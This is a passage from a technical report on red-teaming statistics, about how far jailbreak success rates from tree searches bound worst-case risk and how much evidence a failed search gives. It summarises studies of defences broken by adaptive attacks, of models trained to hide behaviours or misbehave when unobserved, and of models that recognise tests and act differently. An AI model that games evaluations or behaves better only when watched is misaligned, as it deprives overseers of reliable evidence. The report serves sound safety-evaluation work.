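unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n / N)^s
```

The fitted number s is small when many seeds are very hard to break. If 60% of the company's seeds are unbroken after 100 attempts and s = 0.3, the formula predicts that 30% will be unbroken after 1,000, for a success rate of 70%. With s = 0.1, the predicted success rate is only 52%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. They report a mean error of 1.66 percentage points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

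Biroli disputes the assumption that s stays constant as N grows. In his experiments it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, so the last seeds were broken faster than a fixed s would predict. His own model assumes that the logarithms of the seeds' success probabilities follow a bell curve. He fitted it to results from two Qwen2.5 models with 100 random variations per request, then predicted the results for up to 10,000. The predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for Feng and colleagues' method.

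These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the attacks added noise to the target's internal representation of the prompt. In a human check of one model, only 14% of the replies that the main judge had flagged were harmful. The forecasts also held with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, but a curve based on a lenient judge still partly predicts the judge's mistakes.

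In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast what will happen when users send a model many more *different* queries than its developer tested. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, take the ten highest, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide which risks need attention, but a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%.

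The same forecasts can help a tester decide where to spend money. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap attacker model and one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. They picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

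None of this directly supports extrapolating from a tree search. Feng and colleagues assume independent attempts, Jones and colleagues assume attackers who do not adapt, and Biroli excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR. In a tree search, each attempt depends on earlier replies. The chance of success can rise as the attacker model uses those replies to improve its prompts, or fall as the frontier fills with variations on an approach that doesn't work.

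The ContextualJailbreak figures provide a rough check of Feng and colleagues' formula. On GPT-OSS 120B, the search had reached the top score on 28% of requests after 10 attempts and 46% after 50. Fitted to those two points, the formula predicts 52% at 100 attempts, but the search reached 72%. Of the 27 requests still below the top score after 50 attempts, the formula predicts that 3 would reach it by attempt 100, and 13 did.

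Extrapolation can also overestimate the risk. The results in the ten-seed example fit two possibilities. The six unbroken seeds may be impossible for this search to break, in which case the success rate will stay at 40%. Or each may have a 0.2% chance of breaking per attempt, which would take the rate to about 90% by attempt 1,000. A tester who wants a forecast can fit the curve to the first half of the attempts and check how well it predicts the second half. The tester should report the forecast and its assumptions alongside the measured rate, not instead of it.

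### Choosing the cap and keeping to it

The cap should come from the threat model, because K is part of what the test measures. A tester can fix it in five steps before the main test:

1. Estimate how many attempts the attacker could make, given rate limits, costs and patience. A limit per account means little if anyone can open ten accounts.
2. Multiply that number by the number of seeds and by the cost of an attempt, including the attacker and judge calls. If the total is too high, use the largest cap that the budget allows and describe the result as success within that many attempts.
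3. Run the spare seeds with a cap two or three times higher. If the curve is still rising at the planned cap, say so in the report, and raise the cap if the threat model and the budget allow it.
4. Write down what counts as an attempt. The rule should cover network errors, restarts and prompts that the program deletes before sending. AutoPI, for instance, counts an attempt that it could not score because of an error, but not a prompt that failed its checks.
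5. Use the same cap for every seed and every version of the target, and record the attempt at which each success came.

Suppose the recipe assistant accepts 50 messages a day from each account, and the company thinks that a customer who still has no poem after two days will give up. That gives the K = 100 in the company's specification. The off-topic check will leave some campaigns short of 100 attempts, so the company also needs a rule for restarting the search until it succeeds or has used all 100.

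The hardest part is keeping to the cap once results come in. Suppose the search breaks 18 of the 50 seeds with a cap of 100 attempts each, and the testers then give ten near misses another 100 attempts each and break three of them. The success rate within 100 attempts is still 36%. The new total of 21 seeds, or 42%, isn't the rate within 200 attempts, because the other 22 unbroken seeds got only 100 attempts each.

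## Why the measured success rate is a floor for the worst case

Suppose the recipe company keeps to its cap of 100 attempts and its search succeeds on 20 of the 50 seeds. Each confirmed success is a working attack, so the best possible attacker could succeed on at least those 20 seeds. The search failed on the other 30, but a better attacker might succeed on some or all of them, so the worst-case success rate on these seeds could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

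### The direction of the bound

The same argument in symbols uses α, the attack success probability, for different attackers:

```
A     = all attackers that the threat model allows
α(a)  = probability that attacker a succeeds on a seed from the test set
α*    = the largest α(a) of any attacker in A (the worst-case success)

If the search is in A:        α(search) ≤ α*
Robustness, by definition:    1 - α* ≤ 1 - α(search)
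```

The search therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case success and an upper bound on robustness. More testing can raise that lower bound but can't reduce it. Suppose the search succeeds on 20 of 50 seeds, and an employee then spends an afternoon on the same seeds and succeeds on 9 that the search missed. An attacker with both sets of prompts has a working attack on 29 seeds, or 58%.

The measured rate may not be a floor if it includes false successes, which raise it without showing that an attack exists. The search must also stay within the threat model, so if customers can't return to an earlier point in a conversation, the search can't either. Random sampling adds some uncertainty too, especially when generalising beyond the 50 seeds.

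Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness and mathematical proofs as giving a lower bound. This correct use of "upper bound" may be why people mistakenly call an attack's success rate an upper bound on *adversarial success*. It is a lower bound, because greater robustness means less adversarial success.

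| Evidence | Worst-case success | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A search succeeds on 40% of the seeds | At least 40% | At most 60% |
| A proof rules out every attack on 30% of the seeds | At most 70% | At least 30% |

The 40% is not an upper bound on adversarial success, because the employee would have succeeded on a twenty-first seed in an afternoon while staying within the threat model.

### TAP and a gradient method on Llama 2

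A failed search can be misleading. When Mehrotra and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B, TAP succeeded on 2 of 50 seeds (4%) and PAIR on none. They also tried prompts that had worked on Vicuna, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, 136 from TAP and 99 from PAIR, and none worked on Llama 2. A tester with only these results would have had good reason to call the model robust.

But GCG, the gradient method that needs the model's weights, succeeded on 54% of the seeds. The comparison is uneven because GCG used about 256,000 queries per seed and TAP used a mean of 66. Mehrotra and colleagues also took the GCG figure from the PAIR paper instead of rerunning the attack. Still, anyone could download Llama 2 and run GCG on their own hardware, so a realistic threat model for Llama 2 has to include GCG.

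The 54% was also only a floor. When Chen and colleagues attacked the same model with 50 requests, GCG succeeded on 52% of them and I²-GCG, their improved version, succeeded on all of them. Their judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, which may have inflated both figures, but they used the same judge for both attacks.

A stronger attacker model might not have helped TAP much. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that the Llama 2 models were unusually resistant to prompts written by language models, even when the attacker model was far more capable. TAP searches only for prompts of this kind, so it would miss weaknesses to other kinds of attack.

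### Twelve defences that had looked safe

The study by Nasr and colleagues shows how often defences that pass their original tests fail later ones. The 12 defences were of four types: special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. The team attacked them with four methods, all of which propose candidates, score them, select the best and update:

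- A gradient attack, which the team used on only one defence because such attacks are still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model made five tries per session over 32 sessions and learned from its scores. It could read the method section of the paper that introduced the defence.
- An evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier prompts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
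- A contest for human attackers.

The team checked every success by hand. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every test case against Circuit Breakers, a training defence. Against Meta-SecAlign, another training defence, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%.

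The search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break this model too, but they haven't tested that.

The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the evolutionary search, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Most submissions failed, though. Against MELON, one of the secret-based defences, at most 2.4% succeeded on any model.

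The comparison favours the humans, because many people attacked each scenario while the search ran only once, without restarts. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is strong evidence that the search missed working attacks, but weaker evidence that a typical person is better than the search at finding them.

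Nasr and colleagues object to low-effort, generic attacks such as GCG and TAP because these attacks aren't tailored to the defence, and a developer can usually defeat one fixed strategy. They argue that even a strong test cannot prove that a defence is robust and can only show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

Many of the original near-zero results came from static tests, so the study doesn't measure how often a failed tree search is misleading. The Llama 2 comparison is more direct evidence, though it covers only one model.

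### Why a search misses attacks that exist

A search can fail because its attacker model never writes a prompt that would work. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models on 50 harmful requests, with PAIR, TAP and two other attacks. They removed the attacker models' safety training so that refusals wouldn't affect the results. To measure general capability, they used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. More capable attackers did better, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For most models, the median trend was:

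```
logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) - logit(target's score)) - 0.79

logit(p) = log(p / (1 - p))
```

For a target that scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, this predicts:

| Attacker model's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |

The target is the same in every row. A tester who used the weakest attacker model and reported 8% as a ceiling would be wrong by a factor of eight. The trend is only rough, though, and the early Llama models don't fit it. Panfilov and colleagues note that some strategies humans discovered work on many models but don't emerge naturally from automated attacks.

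Misleading scores can also steer a search away from attacks that would work. Chen and colleagues tested I²-GCG on Llama-3-8B with a filter that rejects unnatural text. In runs of 100 steps, it succeeded 88% of the time when the search scored prompts with the filter in place, but only 8% when it scored them without the filter. A tree search would have a similar problem if it scored replies from the bare model when customers use a product with filters.

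Randomness in a defence can also make scores misleading. Some defences randomly alter the prompt before it reaches the model, so the same prompt may score well once and badly the next time. I²-GCG failed on 62% to 88% of requests against three such defences. Chen and colleagues think the true robustness is much lower, because the attack could add 20 tokens, enough to change the meaning of a request.

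Pruning is harder to study because testers rarely know which attacks a search has missed. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studied a problem small enough to check every option. The target infers a program from a few examples, much as a spreadsheet works out how to fill a column, and the attacker corrupts some of those examples. On 60 tasks that required two corruptions, an exhaustive search succeeded every time and a greedy search never did. The first corruption looked harmless until the attacker added the second, so the greedy search had no reason to choose the right first corruption.

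A beam search that kept 32 candidates also succeeded on all 60 tasks. But each task had only 18 or 21 possible first corruptions, so the beam could keep them all. The result is weak evidence about how a beam that has to prune would perform. Si and Zhang also point out that even a failed exhaustive search rules out only attacks in its own pool of candidates.

### A ceiling for a weaker attacker

The best defence of the phrase "upper bound on adversarial success" is that it refers to a weaker attacker than the best possible one. If the tester is at least as strong as that attacker in every relevant way, then:

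```
α(named attacker) ≤ α(tester) ≤ α*
```

Chen and colleagues argue that an attack with full knowledge of the model and its defence should do at least as well as one with less information, so its success rate should be a cautious estimate of how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply similar reasoning to a specific type of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their red team is human, and its members need at least as much access as the novice, more skill on average, competitive resources and good incentives to succeed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also gives the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It recommends keeping the team separate from the people who built the defences,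 to reduce shared blind spots.

For a tree search, the argument requires at least the named attacker's access, budget, skill and range of methods.

**Access** is the easiest to check, because the tester can list what each side can see and change. The list also has to include what each side knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A tester without that knowledge would have underestimated the success rate of an attacker who had read the MELON paper.

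**Budget** is also measurable if both sides use the same units. Clymer and colleagues measure the time that people spend getting around the safeguards. They don't ban red-team accounts during the main test, but a separate team estimates how much time bans would have added, and they include it in the total. It is harder to decide whether to count the budget of one attacker or of everyone who might attack. A search that matches one customer's 100 attempts falls short of what a thousand customers could try if they shared what they learned.

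The tester can only partly check **skill**, by asking people who resemble the named attacker to try the seeds on which the search failed. Suppose ten inexperienced staff members each spend an hour on the recipe company's 30 remaining seeds. If they all fail, 40% is a more plausible ceiling for an ordinary customer. If they succeed on three seeds, the floor rises to 46%.

A novice can also copy or buy an expert's jailbreak, so an approximate ceiling can quickly go out of date. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release, looks for new attacks on social media and black markets, and buys those that a novice could afford. The developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, to leave time to respond.

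**Range of methods** is the hardest condition to check because nobody has a complete list. Chen and colleagues' results show that access to the defence can fail to make up for a narrow range. On Vicuna with one of the random defences, I²-GCG had full access and succeeded on 18% of requests. ICA, an attack that builds its prompts differently, had no access to the defence and succeeded on 84%. The refusal-phrase judge may have counted some useless replies as successes, but the gap is large. I²-GCG could only add a short suffix, a restriction ICA did not have.

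If a tester meets the conditions on access and budget and has some evidence that the other two hold, they can reasonably call the rate a cautious estimate for the named attacker. This is still a judgement about people and methods, and one unexpected success can overturn it.

### Formal certificates

A formal certificate can set a ceiling for the worst case because it covers every attack in a defined set, including ones nobody has thought of. Most certificates for language models use *randomised smoothing*. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, classifies each one and combines the results. An attacker's edits may not be able to change the combined result if they can affect only a limited share of the copies.

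Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide all but k randomly chosen tokens of the user's message in each copy. The system prompt and chat template stay visible, and the certificate assumes that the attacker can't change them. If the message has N tokens and the attacker replaces r of them, the chance that a copy shows none of the replacements is:

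```
P0 = C(N - r, k) / C(N, k)

C(n, k) = the number of ways to choose k items from n
```

The attacker can change at most a share 1 − P0 of the votes. A refusal therefore survives if the share of copies that vote to refuse is greater than 3/2 − P0. For a message of 20 tokens, the required share is:

| Tokens visible in each copy | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced | 5 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
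| 10 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 75% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 78% | 95% |

The guarantee is stronger when the model sees less of the message, but the model then has more difficulty recognising a harmful request. Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model to classify these partial messages, and the system abstains if the vote is too close.

The published inequality is weaker than this one. In the same terms, it requires only a share greater than 1 − P0. With five visible tokens, it would certify a bare majority against one replacement, even though that replacement could change a quarter of the votes. Anyone relying on the published certificates would need to recalculate them with the stricter condition.

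Chen and colleagues certify a detector that flags harmful prompts. With GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B, it covered an average of 6.41 within a region that included padding after the request. Establishing each guarantee with 99% confidence took a million random copies per prompt.

Those guarantees depend on a very sensitive detector, which flags a prompt if its average score over the random copies exceeds 0.000046. When Chen and colleagues recalculated a sample of results with a threshold of 0.1, the average guarantee fell to zero replacements. They chose the lower threshold using harmless prompts, but did not independently measure how often it would flag harmless prompts in general.

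Larger guarantees of this kind may not make sense for short requests. Changing two or three important words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a good detector should then change its answer. The average limit was about 2.12 tokens by the researchers' annotations, so the GPT-4o result was already close to it. But TAP rewrites the whole prompt, which usually changes far more than two tokens, so a certificate for small edits doesn't cover most of the prompts that a tree search sends.

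Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attacks themselves. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds, because attack success declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces it with a probability based on observed GCG and PAIR attacks. This is more realistic, but a new kind of attack might not follow the same pattern.

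Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that rewrites the altered copies into normal text. Their guarantee holds if the model refuses each copy often enough:

```
required refusal rate per copy = 1/2 + sqrt( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

N = number of copies
ε = acceptable chance that the defence fails
```

With 10 copies and ε = 5%, the guarantee requires the model to refuse each copy at least 89% of the time. The mathematics is sound, but the refusal rate depends on the attack. If someone finds a prompt whose copies the model refuses only 40% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply, and adding more copies makes the attack more likely to succeed.

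A system's design can also set a ceiling on the worst case. Some AI agents choose all their actions before they read any untrusted text, so an instruction planted in that text can't add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their evolutionary search because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next action depends on what it reads. The recipe company could get a similar guarantee by having its assistant return only recipes from a fixed database. No customer could then get it to write a new poem about trains, but it also couldn't answer a question about substituting an ingredient.

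## How much a failed search proves

Suppose the recipe company updates its assistant and reruns the search, which now fails on all 50 seeds. The testers have to decide how much safer to consider the assistant. Medical researchers face the same problem when a clinical study of a drug finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the study looked for side effects, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. Kaur accounts for the number of trials with an upper bound on the success rate, and for thoroughness with a likelihood ratio that depends on how well the search finds weaknesses that exist.

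### One campaign is one trial

Both calculations need the number of independent trials. The company's 50 campaigns sent up to 5,000 prompts, but Kaur argues against counting each prompt as a trial, because each prompt in an adaptive search depends on earlier replies. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A bad first idea can keep a whole campaign on the wrong approach, so the hundredth refusal may add little evidence beyond the first few.

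A campaign counts as another trial only if the tester starts the search with no information from earlier campaigns. The company's program meets this condition as long as its attacker model doesn't learn between seeds. A program that reuses prompts from successful campaigns, or moves its budget towards weak areas as CART does, doesn't meet it. A campaign also doesn't count if its frontier emptied before the program sent anything.

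Published results can be unclear about whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive single responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

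Branches cause a similar problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Petri in which a single audit could have several branches. It counted each outcome on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over branches. For a search that needs only one success, the "any branch" count is the one that uses the campaign as the unit.

### The bound after zero successes

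Let p be the probability that a campaign succeeds on a seed drawn at random. If the campaigns are independent, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to a chosen level α, usually 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = α
        p = 1 - α^(1/n)
```

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small trials in which no patient has the side effect. With n = 50 and α = 5%, the bound is 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, 50 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer, 6%, and is easier to remember.

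| What the tester counts | n | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 50 | 5.8% |
| Queries to the target | 5,000 | 0.06% |

Counting queries instead of campaigns makes the assistant look almost a hundred times safer. This would be misleading even if the queries were independent, because a 0.06% chance of success per query gives a 5.8% chance of at least one success in a campaign of 100 queries. Since the queries depend on each other, the 0.06% isn't a valid bound on anything.

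The 5.8% bound applies to this search, with its attacker model and cap of 100 attempts, on further seeds drawn from the same logs in the same way. It doesn't apply to other kinds of request or to other attackers, who may use methods the search never tries. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test requests to real ones, zero failures in the test put no limit on the failure rate in real use, since the harm could be concentrated in requests the test hardly ever draws.

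The bound also assumes that the judge recognises every success. If the judge recognises a success in only 80% of the campaigns that contain one, the bound rises to 5.8% / 0.8, or 7.3%. To get the bound below 1%, the company would need 299 campaigns, which could take nearly 30,000 queries.

### Seeds that succeed and fail together

The formula treats the results on different seeds as independent, but the company drew five seeds from each of ten categories. An assistant that resists one request for a poem will probably resist the other four, so the five results contain less information than five unrelated ones. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965:

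```
design effect             = 1 + (m - 1) × ρ
effective number of seeds = n / design effect

m = seeds per cluster (the average, if clusters differ in size)
ρ = share of the total variance that lies between clusters
```

When ρ is 0, seeds in the same category are no more alike than any others. When it is 1, they all succeed or all fail. For the company's 50 seeds:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of seeds | Approximate upper bound |
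|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 36 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 28 | 10.2% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10 | 25.9% |

The bounds are approximate because the design effect describes variance, and an effective number of seeds isn't a real sample size. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.2, that model gives a bound of 8.2% instead of 10.2%. Clustering weakens a null result under both methods.

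Large clusters of correlated answers can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. The study also notes that using the same prompts for every model helps when comparing models, because each is then tested on the same mix of easy and hard prompts.

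The company can't estimate ρ from a search that failed completely, because 50 identical results have no variance. It would have to estimate ρ on a model where the search sometimes succeeds, such as the older assistant it uses as a positive control, or assume a high value to be cautious.

### Would the search have found a weakness?

A search with a hopeless attacker model would also fail on 50 seeds, and the formula would give it the same bound of 5.8%. To find out whether the failure is informative, Kaur compares how likely it would be under two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable:

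```
q1 = probability that a campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe
q0 = probability that a campaign succeeds if the model is acceptable

likelihood ratio after n failed campaigns = [(1 - q1) / (1 - q0)]^n
evidence in bits                          = n × log2[(1 - q0) / (1 - q1)]
```

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

Suppose the search succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. It then fails with probability 0.1 if the model is unsafe and 0.9 if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable after a failed search is therefore 1/9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A tester who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%. By Kaur's calculation, a static test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence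 if an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000.

Suppose the search also succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, perhaps because the judge is lenient or many seeds are harmless. One failed campaign then gives only 0.58 bits of evidence.

| q1 | q0 | Failed campaigns | Odds of "unsafe" divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
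| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 | 0 |

Both searches succeed against unsafe models 90% of the time, but five failures of the undiscriminating search are weaker evidence than one failure of the discriminating search. A high attack success rate therefore isn't enough to make a search's failures informative. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on real searches.

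How much evidence a company needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds of "unsafe" are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes three failed campaigns with the discriminating search, or twelve with the other.

The formula gives implausible answers when n is large, because the campaigns all use the same attacker model and evaluator and so share blind spots. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, 50 failed campaigns would provide nearly 160 bits, which amounts to certainty. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of being unsafe in a way that this search can never find, even a million failed campaigns can't divide the odds that the model is unsafe by more than ten, which is 3.3 bits. Once a search has failed several times, a different search or a human tester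 will usually provide more evidence than another repetition.

### Measuring the two rates with controls

To estimate q1, testers run the search on a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. If the recipe company's search succeeds on 45 of 50 seeds against its older assistant, q1 is about 0.9.

Estimating q0 is harder, as Kaur acknowledges, because it requires a model that the testers already know to be acceptable. Suppose the company has a version that it considers good enough, and the search succeeds on 5 of 50 seeds against it. The estimates are then 0.9 for q1 and 0.1 for q0. With only 50 campaigns, however, q1 could be as low as 0.8 and q0 as high as 0.2 at 95% confidence, and a failed campaign would then give 2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. If the company has no acceptable model to test, it can still estimate the evidence cautiously by using the highest plausible value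 of q0.

Testers who lack a natural positive control can train one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, varying how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

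The investigator's success depended heavily on the training. Averaged over its various tools, it identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest. If q0 were 0.1, a failed investigation would provide 0.89 bits of evidence using the rate for the easy controls, but only 0.21 using the rate for the hard ones. Dividing the odds by ten would take 4 independent failures with the easy controls and 16 with the hard ones. These rates don't carry over to tree search, because the investigator had to identify an unknown behaviour, while a tree search tries to trigger a known one. But a tree search's q1 may well depend on the choice of control too. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that relying on one type of training can create false confidence, and that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

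A positive control also has to show the weakness. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked how clearly each model from AuditBench showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model before using it, and kept seven.

In another experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, and five matching models to behave well regardless. Ten attacks, with 100 replies per attack from each model, drew out the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates from both groups. In Kaur's terms, q1 and q0 were about equal, so a failed attack would have provided roughly zero bits of evidence. The attacks supplied the opening words of the reply or asked the model to play another character. A tree search might have done better, but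 if the threat model doesn't let the attacker change the system prompt, the search may never produce the condition that triggers the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues did separate the two groups by fine-tuning a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour were quicker to learn to show it. This gives developers a useful second source of evidence, although the researchers haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

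### When the target recognises the test

A success rate measured on a control is useful only if the target responds to the search as the control does. Suppose the search succeeds against the control 90% of the time, but an unsafe target often detects that it is being tested, so the search succeeds against it only 30% of the time. With q0 = 0.1, each failed campaign then provides 0.36 bits, while the tester believes it provides 3.17.

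Current models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is guessing), and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. However, these models were asked to make this distinction, and a model may not make it unprompted during a test.

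The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls it tentative. But it shows how an older model can be a misleading control for its successor, and the recipe company's control is also an older version.

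Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A search may therefore overstate a weakness as well as miss one, depending on how the target interprets the test's purpose.

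Developers don't always measure the size of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

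Test awareness is probably less of a problem for jailbreaks than for behaviour that a model might hide. Souly and colleagues point out that a model will be just as suspicious of real tasks if they look as much like tests. A chatbot that refuses a strange prompt in a test should therefore refuse the same prompt from a real attacker. But a model could hold off on sabotage until it is confident that nobody is watching. Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no cases. They describe this as initial evidence, and say they might miss a model that sabotages only when it is confident of escaping detection. They also found it difficult to tune their automatic grader without confirmed cases of sabotage, which a positive control could have supplied.

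Branching can make a test easier to recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor 235 turns across several branches instead of 30 turns on one. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than a single-branch audit. They also spent a similar amount of computing on rewriting each of the auditor's messages to look more like real use. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target, it judged the rewritten audits more realistic than genuine conversations in 28% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the most realistic branch from the longer audits. The selected branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may have made them easier to recognise as tests. A tester with a fixed budget may have to choose between searching more widely and being more confident that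 the target behaved naturally.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Testers could run a coding search against such a model as a control. Counting how often the hints appear would help them estimate how often the model treats the search as a test. A different target might still notice other clues that it is being tested.

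### Rare harms

Kaur's conclusions about rare harms depend on assumed rates, because few developers publish measured ones. The calculation gives the number of independent prompts that must all get safe replies before a tester can divide the odds that a model is unsafe by ten, assuming an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Harmful replies from an unsafe model | Independent prompts needed |
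|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. If so, a static test can't provide this much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies, and developers need another kind of evidence. A single harmful reply is still informative at such rates. In a test of 520 prompts, it provides about one bit of evidence that the model is unsafe, while a test with no harmful replies provides 0.004 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

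In the table, the number of prompts grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. Nobody knows whether this also holds for adaptive search, which might need fewer prompts because it builds on promising replies instead of waiting for a rare one to turn up by chance. Kaur calls this the most important open question for the framework and gives a reason for doubt, without presenting it as a proof. If a model settles on one strategy as soon as it detects signs of a test, every campaign measures the effects of that single decision, and running more campaigns can't reveal anything beyond them.

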